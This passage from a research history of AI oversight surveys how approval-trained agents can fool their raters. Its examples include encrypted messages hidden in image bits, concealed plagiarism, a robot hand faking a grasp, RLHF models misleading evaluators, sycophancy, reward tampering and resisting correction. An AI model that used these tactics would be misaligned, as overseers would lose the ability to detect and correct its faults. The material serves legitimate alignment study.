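Taylor and colleagues gave another example, which they admitted was less plausible. A system that generates cat pictures could hide messages in the lowest-order bits of the image, which barely affect the colours and look random anyway. A picture with a million pixels and three colour values per pixel has three million such bits, enough for a short novel. If the system encrypts the message so that only a third party can read it, an overseer without the key can't distinguish it from noise, however intelligent he is. Hugh then can't mark pictures down for hidden messages, so Arthur has no incentive to leave them out.

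### How capable the agent has to be

In these examples, an agent needs much less ability to fool its overseer than in Yudkowsky's. An agent that hacks its user's judgement needs a good model of that user, but a plagiarist needs only one fact about his own work that is hard to discover. He can be worse than Hugh at everything else, including writing. An agent that learns from rewards may not need to understand that it is cheating.

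Taylor and colleagues thought more capable systems would make the problem worse because they are better at finding loopholes in training and tests. They also thought a safeguard was unsatisfactory in the long run if it depended on the system not knowing some fact it could discover. For example, Hugh might check every story against the same ten famous novels and keep the list secret, but this would protect him only until Arthur worked out which novels were on it.

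"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" listed a separate research topic on designing systems that lack any default incentive to manipulate and deceive their operators. Christiano had worried about this incentive in goal-directed agents, which have a reason to hide mistakes in their goals from anyone who might correct them.

Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. A system that optimizes only its next rating has no reason to resist correction, but it will still submit a copied story if Hugh can't tell that it was copied. Even if Hugh could judge every story perfectly, a system that aims to avoid correction may hide its intentions from him. Informed oversight would help Hugh notice some of this concealment, but it wouldn't remove the system's motive for it.

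### Asking the agent for a report

Christiano suggested that the agent should produce a report along with each action to help the overseer evaluate it. If the action is writing a novel, the report could list the books that the story refers to or copies from. Taylor and colleagues wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even when this prevents the action from getting a high score. But an agent trained only for high scores has an incentive to leave out a book it copied from.

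The obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for Hugh's rating plus a bonus for an informative report, can encourage copying. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, identified the weak point as the cases where a good explanation lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. On the figures above, naming the source lowers Arthur's reward by 0.9, so the bonus must exceed that to make him confess. With a bonus of 1, he gets 1 for copying a story and confessing but only 0.6 for writing an original story with nothing to confess, so he will copy stories in order to report them. The commenter on Arbital described the effect more generally, as a reward that produces actions optimized to be rich in information.

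Taylor and colleagues described a mixed objective that might avoid this. The system would choose an action that gets a good rating given the reporting mechanism, and a report that is informative given the action. If a confession earns credit only for the report, having something to confess no longer raises the score of Arthur's story, and the original wins by 0.6 to 0. They didn't know how to train a system this way. Hugh would also have to judge how informative a report is without knowing what it leaves out, much the same difficulty he had with the story. A rival agent in a debate would have a reason to name the missing book, but could do so only if it found the book itself.

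The report's format is another problem. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that could plagiarise, hide messages and commit a third offence that nobody had considered, and said it was not at all clear what sort of report would be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

### Rare checks and a view of the agent's thinking

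Saunders also tried using forbidden actions in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The overseer specifies a set of actions the agent must never take, and the rewards are designed to make the agent prefer any other action to one it knows is forbidden. One application is an agent that must write an original critical analysis using the books in a library, without plagiarizing them.

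Such a scheme is attractive because Hugh might need only a small chance of detecting any particular offence. Using the figures above, if he catches one copied story in 1,000, a penalty of 300 points is just enough to make copying worse than honest work. In discussion, one researcher conceded that a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection was slightly easier to achieve than a 90% chance, but thought the proposal still shared most of the uncertainties of Christiano's original proposal.

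They also disagreed about whether the agent would have to experience the penalty. The scheme's defender said it wouldn't, because it could calculate the expected penalty. The critic answered that this seemed to assume designers could specify what the agent cares about. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would have about a 61% chance of submitting 500 copied stories without being penalized, and by then training would have taught it to copy.

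A more direct remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent chose its action. The overseer would then have all the agent's information, so his ratings could meet Arbital's condition. But he would also have to understand the agent's internal workings, and Arbital called for a solution that assumed less about them. Christiano gave the example of a program that makes original art. The overseer can check which paintings the program consulted if it looks them up in an external memory, but can't simply check if training has stored them in the millions of numbers that make up a neural network. Christiano wasn't sure any general method existed, and thought there might be inherent limits on delegation.

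Even a complete view of the agent's thinking might not be enough. In a 2019 discussion, one commenter pointed out that the attack on the overseer could come from the training process. Because training selects whatever earns high ratings, the agent might follow a line of thought about an unrelated topic that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. An overseer who searched the agent's thoughts for an intention to deceive would find none.

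Another researcher proposed searching earlier versions of the agent for the point where the flaw began to develop, then retraining from just before it. This should work if training changes the agent slowly and every version has a slightly weaker predecessor that people can use to help inspect it. When asked what the inspection would involve, the researcher said this was the hard part and still a very open question.

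### Actions that work for reasons nobody can state

Another 2019 exchange grew out of Christiano's work on designing reward signals. A reader suggested to him that Hugh could avoid much of this by refusing to approve anything he doesn't understand. The reader accepted that this rule would limit the agent to the overseer's own level, but that seemed fine to the reader if later rounds of amplification could raise that level.

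Christiano replied with the example of an action X that has good results in practice, although finding out why is very hard. He thought such regularities might be important for intelligent behaviour. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug that works without knowing how it works. If Hugh rejects every action whose success he can't explain, he can't use X. Amplification might eventually let him understand X, but only once the agent was much more capable, and by then it would have found a more sophisticated action Y that he couldn't explain. Christiano made the same point elsewhere about an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. If people always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up many of the benefits of AI.

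The reader then asked why Hugh couldn't just approve X because he saw that it works. Christiano answered that if the overseer accepts "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something the overseer doesn't, such as why the result is worse than it looks. His example was an AI that defends a computer network and gets a high reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them.

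The reader also suggested giving the overseer access to all the agent's past training data. Christiano agreed that this was one reason for hope, but said an overseer might not learn as much from the data as the agent had, since training had used a great deal of computation to find patterns in it.

Christiano's original 2014 essay accepted that Arthur would miss good actions whose benefits Hugh couldn't foresee. By 2019 Christiano thought an agent limited in this way would lose out to agents trained without the limit. He also conceded that the original design could face the same danger. Hugh sometimes expects an action to turn out well only because similar actions have done so before, and an agent can exploit that kind of reasoning even if nobody waits to see the results.

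The reader also objected that a person with a faulty attack detector could fool himself in the same way, by trying many defences and keeping one that merely stopped the detector from going off. Christiano's concession doesn't fully answer this. The problem then comes partly from learning from results at all, and an AI makes it worse mainly because it can try far more actions and keep track of which ones don't set off the detector.

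### Language models that convince people without being right

Eight years after the MIRI agenda, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether training on approval can make work more convincing without making it more correct. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning a chatbot to score well with a reward model. They did not tell the models to deceive anyone, and they chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure correctness and persuasiveness separately.

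In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with a general reward model, based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, and separately with one based on people's evaluations of arguments like these. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model for this task, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

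Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results on 250 questions per task. Readers had 3 minutes per question and programmers had 10, and both earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
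|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average versus 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so it wasn't due to a few gullible people either.

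Before RLHF, the models also invented evidence, but it was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and they sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more believable and the arguments were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on testing them. Incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was easy to recognize as wrong.

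Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is strong evidence that the flawed reward caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study is weaker evidence about an agent that hides what it knows. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so the evaluators couldn't have read them properly in 3 minutes. Other people, given unlimited time, had worked out the correct answers from the same text. Christiano's imagined Hugh has a few hours and might have done much better. Part of the programming result was also built into the reward, which depended only on passing simple tests, although the evaluators' own tests were new to the model. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they had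 studied only two kinds of task, hadn't compared evaluators of different ability and had asked them only whether answers were right or wrong.

Their attempt to look inside the models bears directly on the remedies proposed in 2016. They used a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity and tries to tell good outputs from bad ones. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code when given a secret cue. On the model from ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. A better probe might have succeeded, but the result is also what the 2019 commenter would have expected if training had selected misleading habits without the model representing them as misleading.

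### Ratings before and after the outcome

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines how models mislead people without telling outright lies. It compares a model before and after RLHF and counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. All four kinds also became substantially more common in a test where the model advises shoppers. The increases were smaller in a test of political neutrality: about 9.8% for weasel words, 6.1% for empty rhetoric, 4.2% for unverified claims and 4.1% for paltering.

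Of these, paltering is the closest to the plagiarist's silence. Suppose a shopping assistant praises a camera's lens but doesn't mention that the camera lacks the feature the customer asked for. The assistant has said nothing false, and the customer rates it well because they don't know the fact that would have lowered the rating.

One response is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, describes a study in which people question a chatbot about a product, decide whether to buy it, and immediately rate their satisfaction. Buyers then learn whether the product meets their requirements. Models trained with hindsight consistently outperformed both the original model and models trained on immediate feedback, including in areas outside their training.

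This gives the overseer some of the information the agent left out, and it works well when the outcome reveals the omission, but often the outcome doesn't. In the study, buyers could discover that a recommendation was misleading, but people who didn't buy the product learned nothing further, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, a reader who enjoys a plagiarized novel may never come across the original. Ratings based on outcomes can also reward multi-step manipulation, as Farquhar and colleagues found in their loan experiment.

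By 2026 researchers were also studying how small biases in the ratings grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which people's preferences tilt the learned reward towards agreement with the user, which then makes the model agree more. It also studies how to diagnose and reduce the effect. Sycophancy requires even less private knowledge than plagiarism, since the model only has to infer what the user believes.

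Christiano and the MIRI researchers expected an agent trained on approval to submit work with hidden faults, such as a copied story or a picture that contains a secret message, and to omit those faults from its explanations. They reasoned that the overseer can reward only what he can detect, and some faults are much easier to commit than to find. They said the agent would need to know only one relevant thing that its overseer did not, and could otherwise be less intelligent than him. They did not say when this behaviour would appear, and left open how often real tasks would contain such faults and whether any general method could expose them.

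## Machine-learning papers, 2016–2018, on agents that learn to fool human raters

Christiano's imagined overseer, Hugh, has hours to think and a staff of assistants, but the people who rated real agents in 2017 watched pairs of video clips a second or two long and usually chose between them within five seconds. Researchers had just begun to describe the problem of agents fooling their overseers in terms of systems they could build, and one of those systems soon learned to appear to do its task without doing it.

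### A cleaning robot and the people who reward it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems and illustrates them with a robot that cleans offices. One is reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy way to score highly that defeats the designers' purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision, or hide whenever people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes.

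"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes cases where a person supplies the reward as especially worrying, because the agent then has an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward." The paper suggests that this form of reward hacking would be particularly hard to avoid. A better view of the agent's work wouldn't help, as it might with the hidden faults that MIRI researchers described the same year, because a person under threat may know exactly how bad the work is and still give it full marks.

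Another of the five problems, scalable oversight, arises when people don't have time to judge every result carefully. Ideally, the robot would maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, which is close to the rating that Christiano's Arthur predicts. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so designers substitute a quicker measure, such as whether the user seems happy on first seeing the room.

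Suppose a properly cleaned office scores 0.8 both at a glance and after a long inspection, while an office with the mess swept under a rug scores 0.9 at a glance and 0.1 after a long inspection. A robot trained only on glances will learn to hide the mess. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the agent its true reward, here the score from the long inspection, on a small fraction of occasions and letting it learn which easily observed signals predict that reward. The robot would then compare 0.8 with 0.1 and clean the office properly. They hoped such training might even encourage the agent to be open with its user. The method works only if the long inspection includes looking under the rug.

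They had several ideas for preventing reward hacking directly:

- A second agent could look for situations that the first one rates highly and a human rates low, though it would have to be the more powerful of the two in some sense.
- An agent that plans ahead could lose reward for planning to replace its reward function, while the penalty still counts.
- Designers could leave a tempting weakness in the system as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploited it. A capable agent might recognize the trap.
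- An agent could be indifferent to certain things, so that it pursued reward without trying to manipulate human behaviour. Armstrong had attempted something similar in 2015.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that a full solution to reward hacking would be very difficult. It suggested that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. The relatively simple systems of 2016 might not have these problems, or designers might be able to correct them without much harm. But the paper noted that agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches.

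### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an agent on human judgement without asking for a judgement of everything it does. Companies later adapted the approach to tune chatbots. The original experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and the agents never saw the programmed score. Three processes run at the same time:

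1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour with a high predicted reward.
2. The system shows a person two short clips of the agent's behaviour. The person picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A reward model, which supplies the predictions in the first step, adjusts to fit all the choices made so far.

The system chooses clips by training several reward models on different samples of the data and looking for pairs of clips on which their predictions differ. This is a rough way to find informative pairs, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

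The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Let R₁ be the total for the first clip and R₂ the total for the second. The model's predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the totals, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 1, the probability is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88%.

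Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 84%. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, as expected, the penalty is about 0.17, and if they pick the second, it is about 1.85. Because of the allowance for random answers, the model never gives either choice less than a 5% chance, however far apart the totals are. This limits the effect of a careless click, since the penalty for a single answer can't exceed about 3.

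The method needed surprisingly little human effort. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, agents trained on real human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

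Unlike Arthur, these agents maximize a sum of future rewards rather than the next rating, so in principle they have an incentive to act now in ways that win approval later. In practice, their only contact with the raters was through the clips.

The instructions told raters to judge only what they saw in a clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. That makes sense if the aim is consistent answers, but it means that only what the clip shows can affect the reward. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. A robot that strained its motors would therefore have got the same ratings as one that moved efficiently.

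"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes an experiment that collected all the human comparisons of the agent's behavior at the beginning, before the agent had learned much. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted. Asking for comparisons throughout training avoids this because people see the endless volley and rate it lower.

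### The hand in front of the camera

Collecting more human comparisons doesn't correct an agent's behavior if the raters like what they see. The best-known example appears in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, but not in the paper itself. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI described this as agents "adopting policies that trick the evaluators".

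The trick works because a flat image from one camera doesn't show depth, so a hand holding a ball can look the same as a hand hovering in front of it. Suppose that early in training, 1 attempt in 200 ends in a real grasp and 1 in 10 ends with the hand in front of the ball by chance. The raters can't tell these apart, and prefer both to a hand waving in empty space. If training makes both outcomes more common in the same proportion until they account for every attempt, about 95% of attempts will be fakes. A real grasp is also harder to perfect, so the share of fakes could easily be higher.

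The agent doesn't need to know that a rater exists. The hand moves more or less at random, people choose the clips that look best to them, the reward model learns what those clips have in common, and training makes such movements more frequent. There is no reason to expect the finished network to contain a representation of the rater or a plan to deceive one. The deception comes from the selection, as Armstrong had argued in 2014 about a search through possible worlds.

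The allowance for random answers doesn't help either, because the raters' mistake about the hand always goes in the same direction. Even a reward model that received the exact position of the hand would learn to reward the fake, because it is trained to predict the raters' choices.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the raters to judge depth. This was a small example of informed oversight, since OpenAI knew what information the raters lacked and could supply it.

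Raters already overrated any clip in which the hand covered the object, and the hand exploited that error. It also misled the raters about what it had done, which made this a minor case of manipulation in effect, though not in intention. It did not change the raters' judgement or values.

In 2017, a system that could barely move a hand fooled its human raters. It didn't have to outwit them, because their view was limited and the training favoured whatever looked good in it. After that, nobody could reasonably maintain that creating false appearances requires high capability. Yudkowsky had AGI in mind when he discussed manipulation, whereas Amodei and colleagues expected sophistication to be necessary only for dangerous hacking.

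The example is much weaker evidence about the more alarming predictions. A robot hand moving at random cannot produce an argument that changes a person's values, and a simple agent is unlikely to find one by chance. The evidence is also thin, because OpenAI gave only a short description and an animation, with no figures for how often the trick appeared or how long it went unnoticed. People spotted the trick and fixed it easily, which is reassuring, but the researchers could not have reported tricks that nobody noticed.

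### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a research programme based on learned rewards and divided reward hacking into gaming and tampering. An agent games the reward when it earns high reward for behaviour that people don't want, as with the robot hand, and tampers when it interferes with the process that produces the reward. It can do this by influencing the feedback from which the reward model learns, for which they cited Armstrong's 2015 paper on agents that steer their teachers.

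*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a 2018 technical report by Everitt and Hutter, examines how a reward-seeking agent's aims can differ from its designer's. It considers rewards that programmers write in advance, rewards that a human gives, and reward functions that the agent learns through interaction. For learned reward functions, it treats corruption of the data as a separate problem and discusses "decoupled" data, an idea related to the decoupled approval that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2020.

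Everitt and Hutter measure misalignment, roughly, as

E[ |u − ũ| ]

where u is the value of what happens by the designer's true preferences and ũ is its value by the agent's measure, after rescaling both to the same average and spread. The expectation covers the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. This makes alignment depend on the agent as well as on the reward. The ratings from a single camera may be accurate for an agent that only ever grasps or misses, and badly wrong for one that has discovered how to cover the object. It follows that tests on a weak agent can give a reward a good record that it won't keep.

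Leike and colleagues took a remedy for tampering from Everitt's thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which they were already citing in 2018. The agent should learn an explicit model of its surroundings, use it to predict the results of different plans, and score those results with its current reward model. Such an agent has no incentive to change its reward function or interfere with the register that stores its reward.

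Suppose Arthur looks after Hugh's attic, and his current reward model gives 8 to a dry attic and 2 to a damp one. He can fix the roof or persuade Hugh that damp is good for old timber. If he persuades Hugh, the reward model will learn from Hugh's new ratings and give a damp attic 9. Arthur will therefore choose persuasion if he counts the reward he will eventually receive, which is 9 rather than 8, but he will fix the roof if he scores both results with his present model, which gives a damp attic only 2.

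However, the remedy does not prevent gaming, because Arthur will still choose a botched repair if the present model already overrates it. Arthur may also resist a sound correction from Hugh, much as the careless agent in "Cake or Death" avoided learning the answer.

Everitt and Hutter later replaced their report with a fuller treatment, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which examines whether a human can keep an arbitrarily intelligent agent of this kind under control. A post about such work, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, lists tampering with users' feedback and willingness to accept correction among the further issues. It also notes that the change may be harder to make in agents that don't learn an explicit model of their surroundings. The agents that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 did not learn such a model.

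Leike and colleagues weren't sure that tampering would be a problem in practice. They called the existing examples somewhat contrived and thought a lot would depend on how well designers followed good software practice. That view is sensible for a register or a piece of code but less reassuring for feedback, because good software practice can protect the channel between Hugh and the reward model without protecting Hugh himself from manipulation.

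"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) describes reward gaming as possibly the greatest weakness of its approach. It reproduces results from an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score rose while the true score plummeted, an early case of over-optimization. The paper's first remedy is to keep asking people for feedback during training, so that they can spot and correct attempts to exploit the model. This works for the Pong agent that learned to prolong volleys without scoring, but not for the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because people fooled by the trick would have rewarded it again.

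Another remedy was to ask people about behaviour that hadn't happened yet. Hugh might describe a bad result in words or judge a hypothetical case, and the reward model would learn to give it a low score before any agent tried it. This works only if Hugh, or someone helping him, thinks of the trick first.

That help was supposed to come from recursive reward modeling, a form of Christiano's amplification in which each agent helps people judge the work of a more capable one. In one example, an agent writes a fantasy novel, and assistant agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose so that the user doesn't have to read the whole book unaided. In the same way, an assistant could have measured the distance between the robot hand and the ball.

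The plan relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The robot hand shows how much this depends on seeing the result, since people can tell whether a hand is holding a ball from some angles but not others. Leike and colleagues recognized a related danger in dividing up the evaluation. If nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the new agent may do anything with that aspect. The novelist's three assistants, for instance, would not notice that the book was a copy of another one. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose the list of things to check and another point out what was missing.

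They also left open whether errors would accumulate from one agent to the next. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of having none would be about 60%. They hoped the process could be made to correct itself, for example by training agents to look for each other's mistakes.

They discussed debate between agents as an alternative, but asked whether people could accurately judge debaters who were much better than them at persuasion and deception. This was one of the few places in the machine-learning papers of the period where the weak point was the rater's judgement rather than what the rater could see of the work.

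### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using a system trained partly on their approval. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback.

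OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI said such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

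Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. That trial was a poor check because it measured much the same approval that had helped cause the problem.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain how a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose users choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The 2017 comparison formula then gives the agreeable answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Designers usually penalize a model for drifting from its original behaviour. If the weight on that penalty is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would then give the agreeable one about 88% of the time.

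OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The episode still fits the general prediction that training on approval produces whatever people approve of, including things they would reject on reflection.

### Who predicted flattery

The early critics' examples were mostly of things other than flattery, so it would be a stretch to credit them with predicting it. Flattery differs from deception because the flatterer doesn't need to hide anything. A user may know that a chatbot praises every business plan and still enjoy the praise.

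Armstrong's siren world comes fairly close, because it seems to confirm the inspector's own ideas about a good life. But he used it to explain how a hideous world could pass inspection, so he was predicting deception. In 2015 he added leading questions, bribes and threats. The LessWrong commenters wrote about hypnosis and hacked overseers, and the MIRI researchers wrote about plagiarism and hidden messages.

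Yudkowsky's argument has the best claim to having predicted flattery. If an agent searches through every way of getting a favourable response, flattery is obviously one of them, and an easy one. But he didn't single it out, and his own examples were of users who gave easier instructions, approved fatal plans or had their judgement hacked.

Amodei and colleagues warned about rewarding a robot for whether the user seems happy, which was the right signal to worry about, but their example of the resulting misbehaviour was a robot hiding a mess under the rug. Leike and colleagues wrote about agents that game or tamper with their reward, and about persuasive debaters. Neither group explicitly predicted flattery, so the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update supports the mechanism they described more than their particular forecasts.

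In 2016 Amodei and colleagues expected agents to hide poor work from the people who reward them and, in the worst case, to coerce those people. In 2018 Leike and colleagues expected agents to exploit mistakes in learned rewards and possibly to corrupt the feedback behind them, and Everitt and Hutter analysed the same kind of corruption. In each case, the cause is training or planning that favours a high reward however the agent gets it. Amodei and colleagues thought dangerous hacking might take a sophisticated agent. Leike and colleagues expected surprising behaviour to become more likely as agents improved, although they thought those agents might also be better at avoiding harm. Everitt and Hutter were concerned mainly with AGI. None of them named a threshold or a date for manipulation, and they left open how often agents would influence the rater rather than only exploit what the rater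 couldn't see.

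## Hibbard in 2014 and Demski in 2018 on letting the present human judge plans to change the human

In 2018 Leike and colleagues recommended that an agent score its plans with its current reward model, so that it gains nothing by corrupting its future one. The same idea can protect the person whose ratings the reward model learns from. Bill Hibbard in 2014 and Abram Demski in 2018 both expected a capable AI to change the people who judge it, and both looked to those people's present judgement for protection.

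### An AI that operates on its judges

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and was also affiliated with MIRI, first released *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014 and dated its first edition November 2015. In the book, he admitted that he had once made the mistake he was warning about (Hibbard, 2015). In 2001 he had proposed that an AI learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later saw that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. A drawing in the book shows an AI that earns rewards by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the rewards keep coming whether it helps him or not.

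Hibbard called this corrupting the reward generator. He credited earlier versions of the worry to Daniel Dewey and to Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI and wrote in 2005 that an AI might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it.

The problem also affects the design Hibbard develops in the book. His AI first learns a detailed model of the world, including the people in it. To compare possible futures, it asks the simulated people in each one to rate their lives from 0 to 1, and averages the answers. Nobody has to write down human values as a set of rules, which Hibbard thought people could never do adequately. But the AI will have had time to change the people in these futures, and if it has operated on all of them, they may all answer 1.

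Hibbard's remedy is to change who answers. In simplified notation, let v_d(t, F) be the value that person d, as they are at time t, would give to a possible future F. With n people, the AI scores that future as

U(F) = (1/n) Σ v_d(t, F)

The AI can raise the score by altering the judges if t is a time in the future F, but not if t is the present, because nothing it does later will change what people value today.

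Hibbard's full version is a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) with three arguments, u(h_m, h_x, h′). The first is the history from which the AI learned its model of the world, the second determines when the judges live, and the third is the possible future they are judging. When the AI chooses its actions, Hibbard sets the second argument equal to the first, so the judges are today's people.

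A person today can't experience a future that hasn't happened, so in Hibbard's proposal the AI runs its model of the world twice, once at the possible future and once at the present. It shows the simulated present-day judge pictures and sounds from the future, and the judge explores by controlling the view before giving a value. The simulation is partly random, so the AI averages the judge's values over the ways the interaction might go.

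Hibbard also had to decide who counts as a judge. If the AI could add people, it might create new ones who were easy to please, so he fixed the list at the present population. Letting the AI remove people would be just as risky. Suppose three people value a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.6. If the AI could drop the dead from its calculation, killing the third person would raise the average to 0.85. Hibbard counts a dead person's value as 0, so the killing would lower the average to about 0.57.

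### What the present judge can miss

The AI supplies the software for the tour and searches for the future that gets the best response. Hibbard acknowledged that a tour is less accurate than living somewhere, but thought it reasonable to expect people as a whole to give low values to catastrophes they could see. This expectation offers little protection against Armstrong's siren worlds, whose horrors are where the inspectors don't look. Hibbard knew of no other way to get human values out of the AI's model.

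Another difficulty is that people's values change. Hibbard thought it would be catastrophic for AI systems to run the world by values people had outgrown, and asked whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. His AI therefore has to relearn human values periodically, perhaps at every step. At each update, it takes its values from people it has already had a chance to influence.

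Suppose Hugh wants to keep a dam, and values a future with it at 0.8 and one without it at 0.3. The AI predicts that if he visits the flooded valley, he will change his mind, and that it will then remove the dam after its next update. If it judges this outcome by Hugh's present values, it has a reason to keep him away from the valley. Hibbard cites Armstrong, who called this sort of behaviour motivated value selection.

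Hibbard made the update part of the AI's definition, so the AI can't decline it but can still influence what the update will be. He hoped that agents able to model themselves could avoid the conflict. The present Hugh might also help by giving a low value to any future in which the AI has kept him ignorant, but he would have to notice that ignorance on the tour.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

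Demski (2018) arrived at a similar idea in *Stable Pointers to Value II* by comparing designs for AI agents. He began with standard reinforcement learners, among which he included AIXI. These agents predict the reward they will receive and choose actions to increase it, so they have an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who wrote the retrospective on Christiano's programme, described the easy problem slightly differently, as an agent editing its own utility function to give higher scores.

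The problem is easy because a known design, the observation-utility agent, solves it. This agent scores possible futures with its current utility function, much as Leike and colleagues recommended, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Byrnes traces the design through Dewey in 2011 to Nick Hay in 2005.

The hard problem appears when the utility function has to refer to a person. Suppose it scores a plan by how much Hugh likes it. The agent has no reason to edit the function, but Hugh is part of the world, so the agent can raise the score by changing him. Demski wrote that definitions of how much a human likes a plan are usually open to manipulation, often to the point of wireheading.

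He saw Christiano's approval-directed agents as a way around this. An observation-utility agent makes the utility function part of how it chooses, and an approval-directed agent also includes the human's judgement.

### One plan and two judges

Suppose Hugh rates on a scale from 0 to 10, and Arthur can either fix Hugh's leaking roof or carry out the plan "persuade Hugh to rate everything 10".

| Plan | Hugh's rating after the plan succeeds | Hugh's rating now, if he understands the plan |
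|---|---|---|
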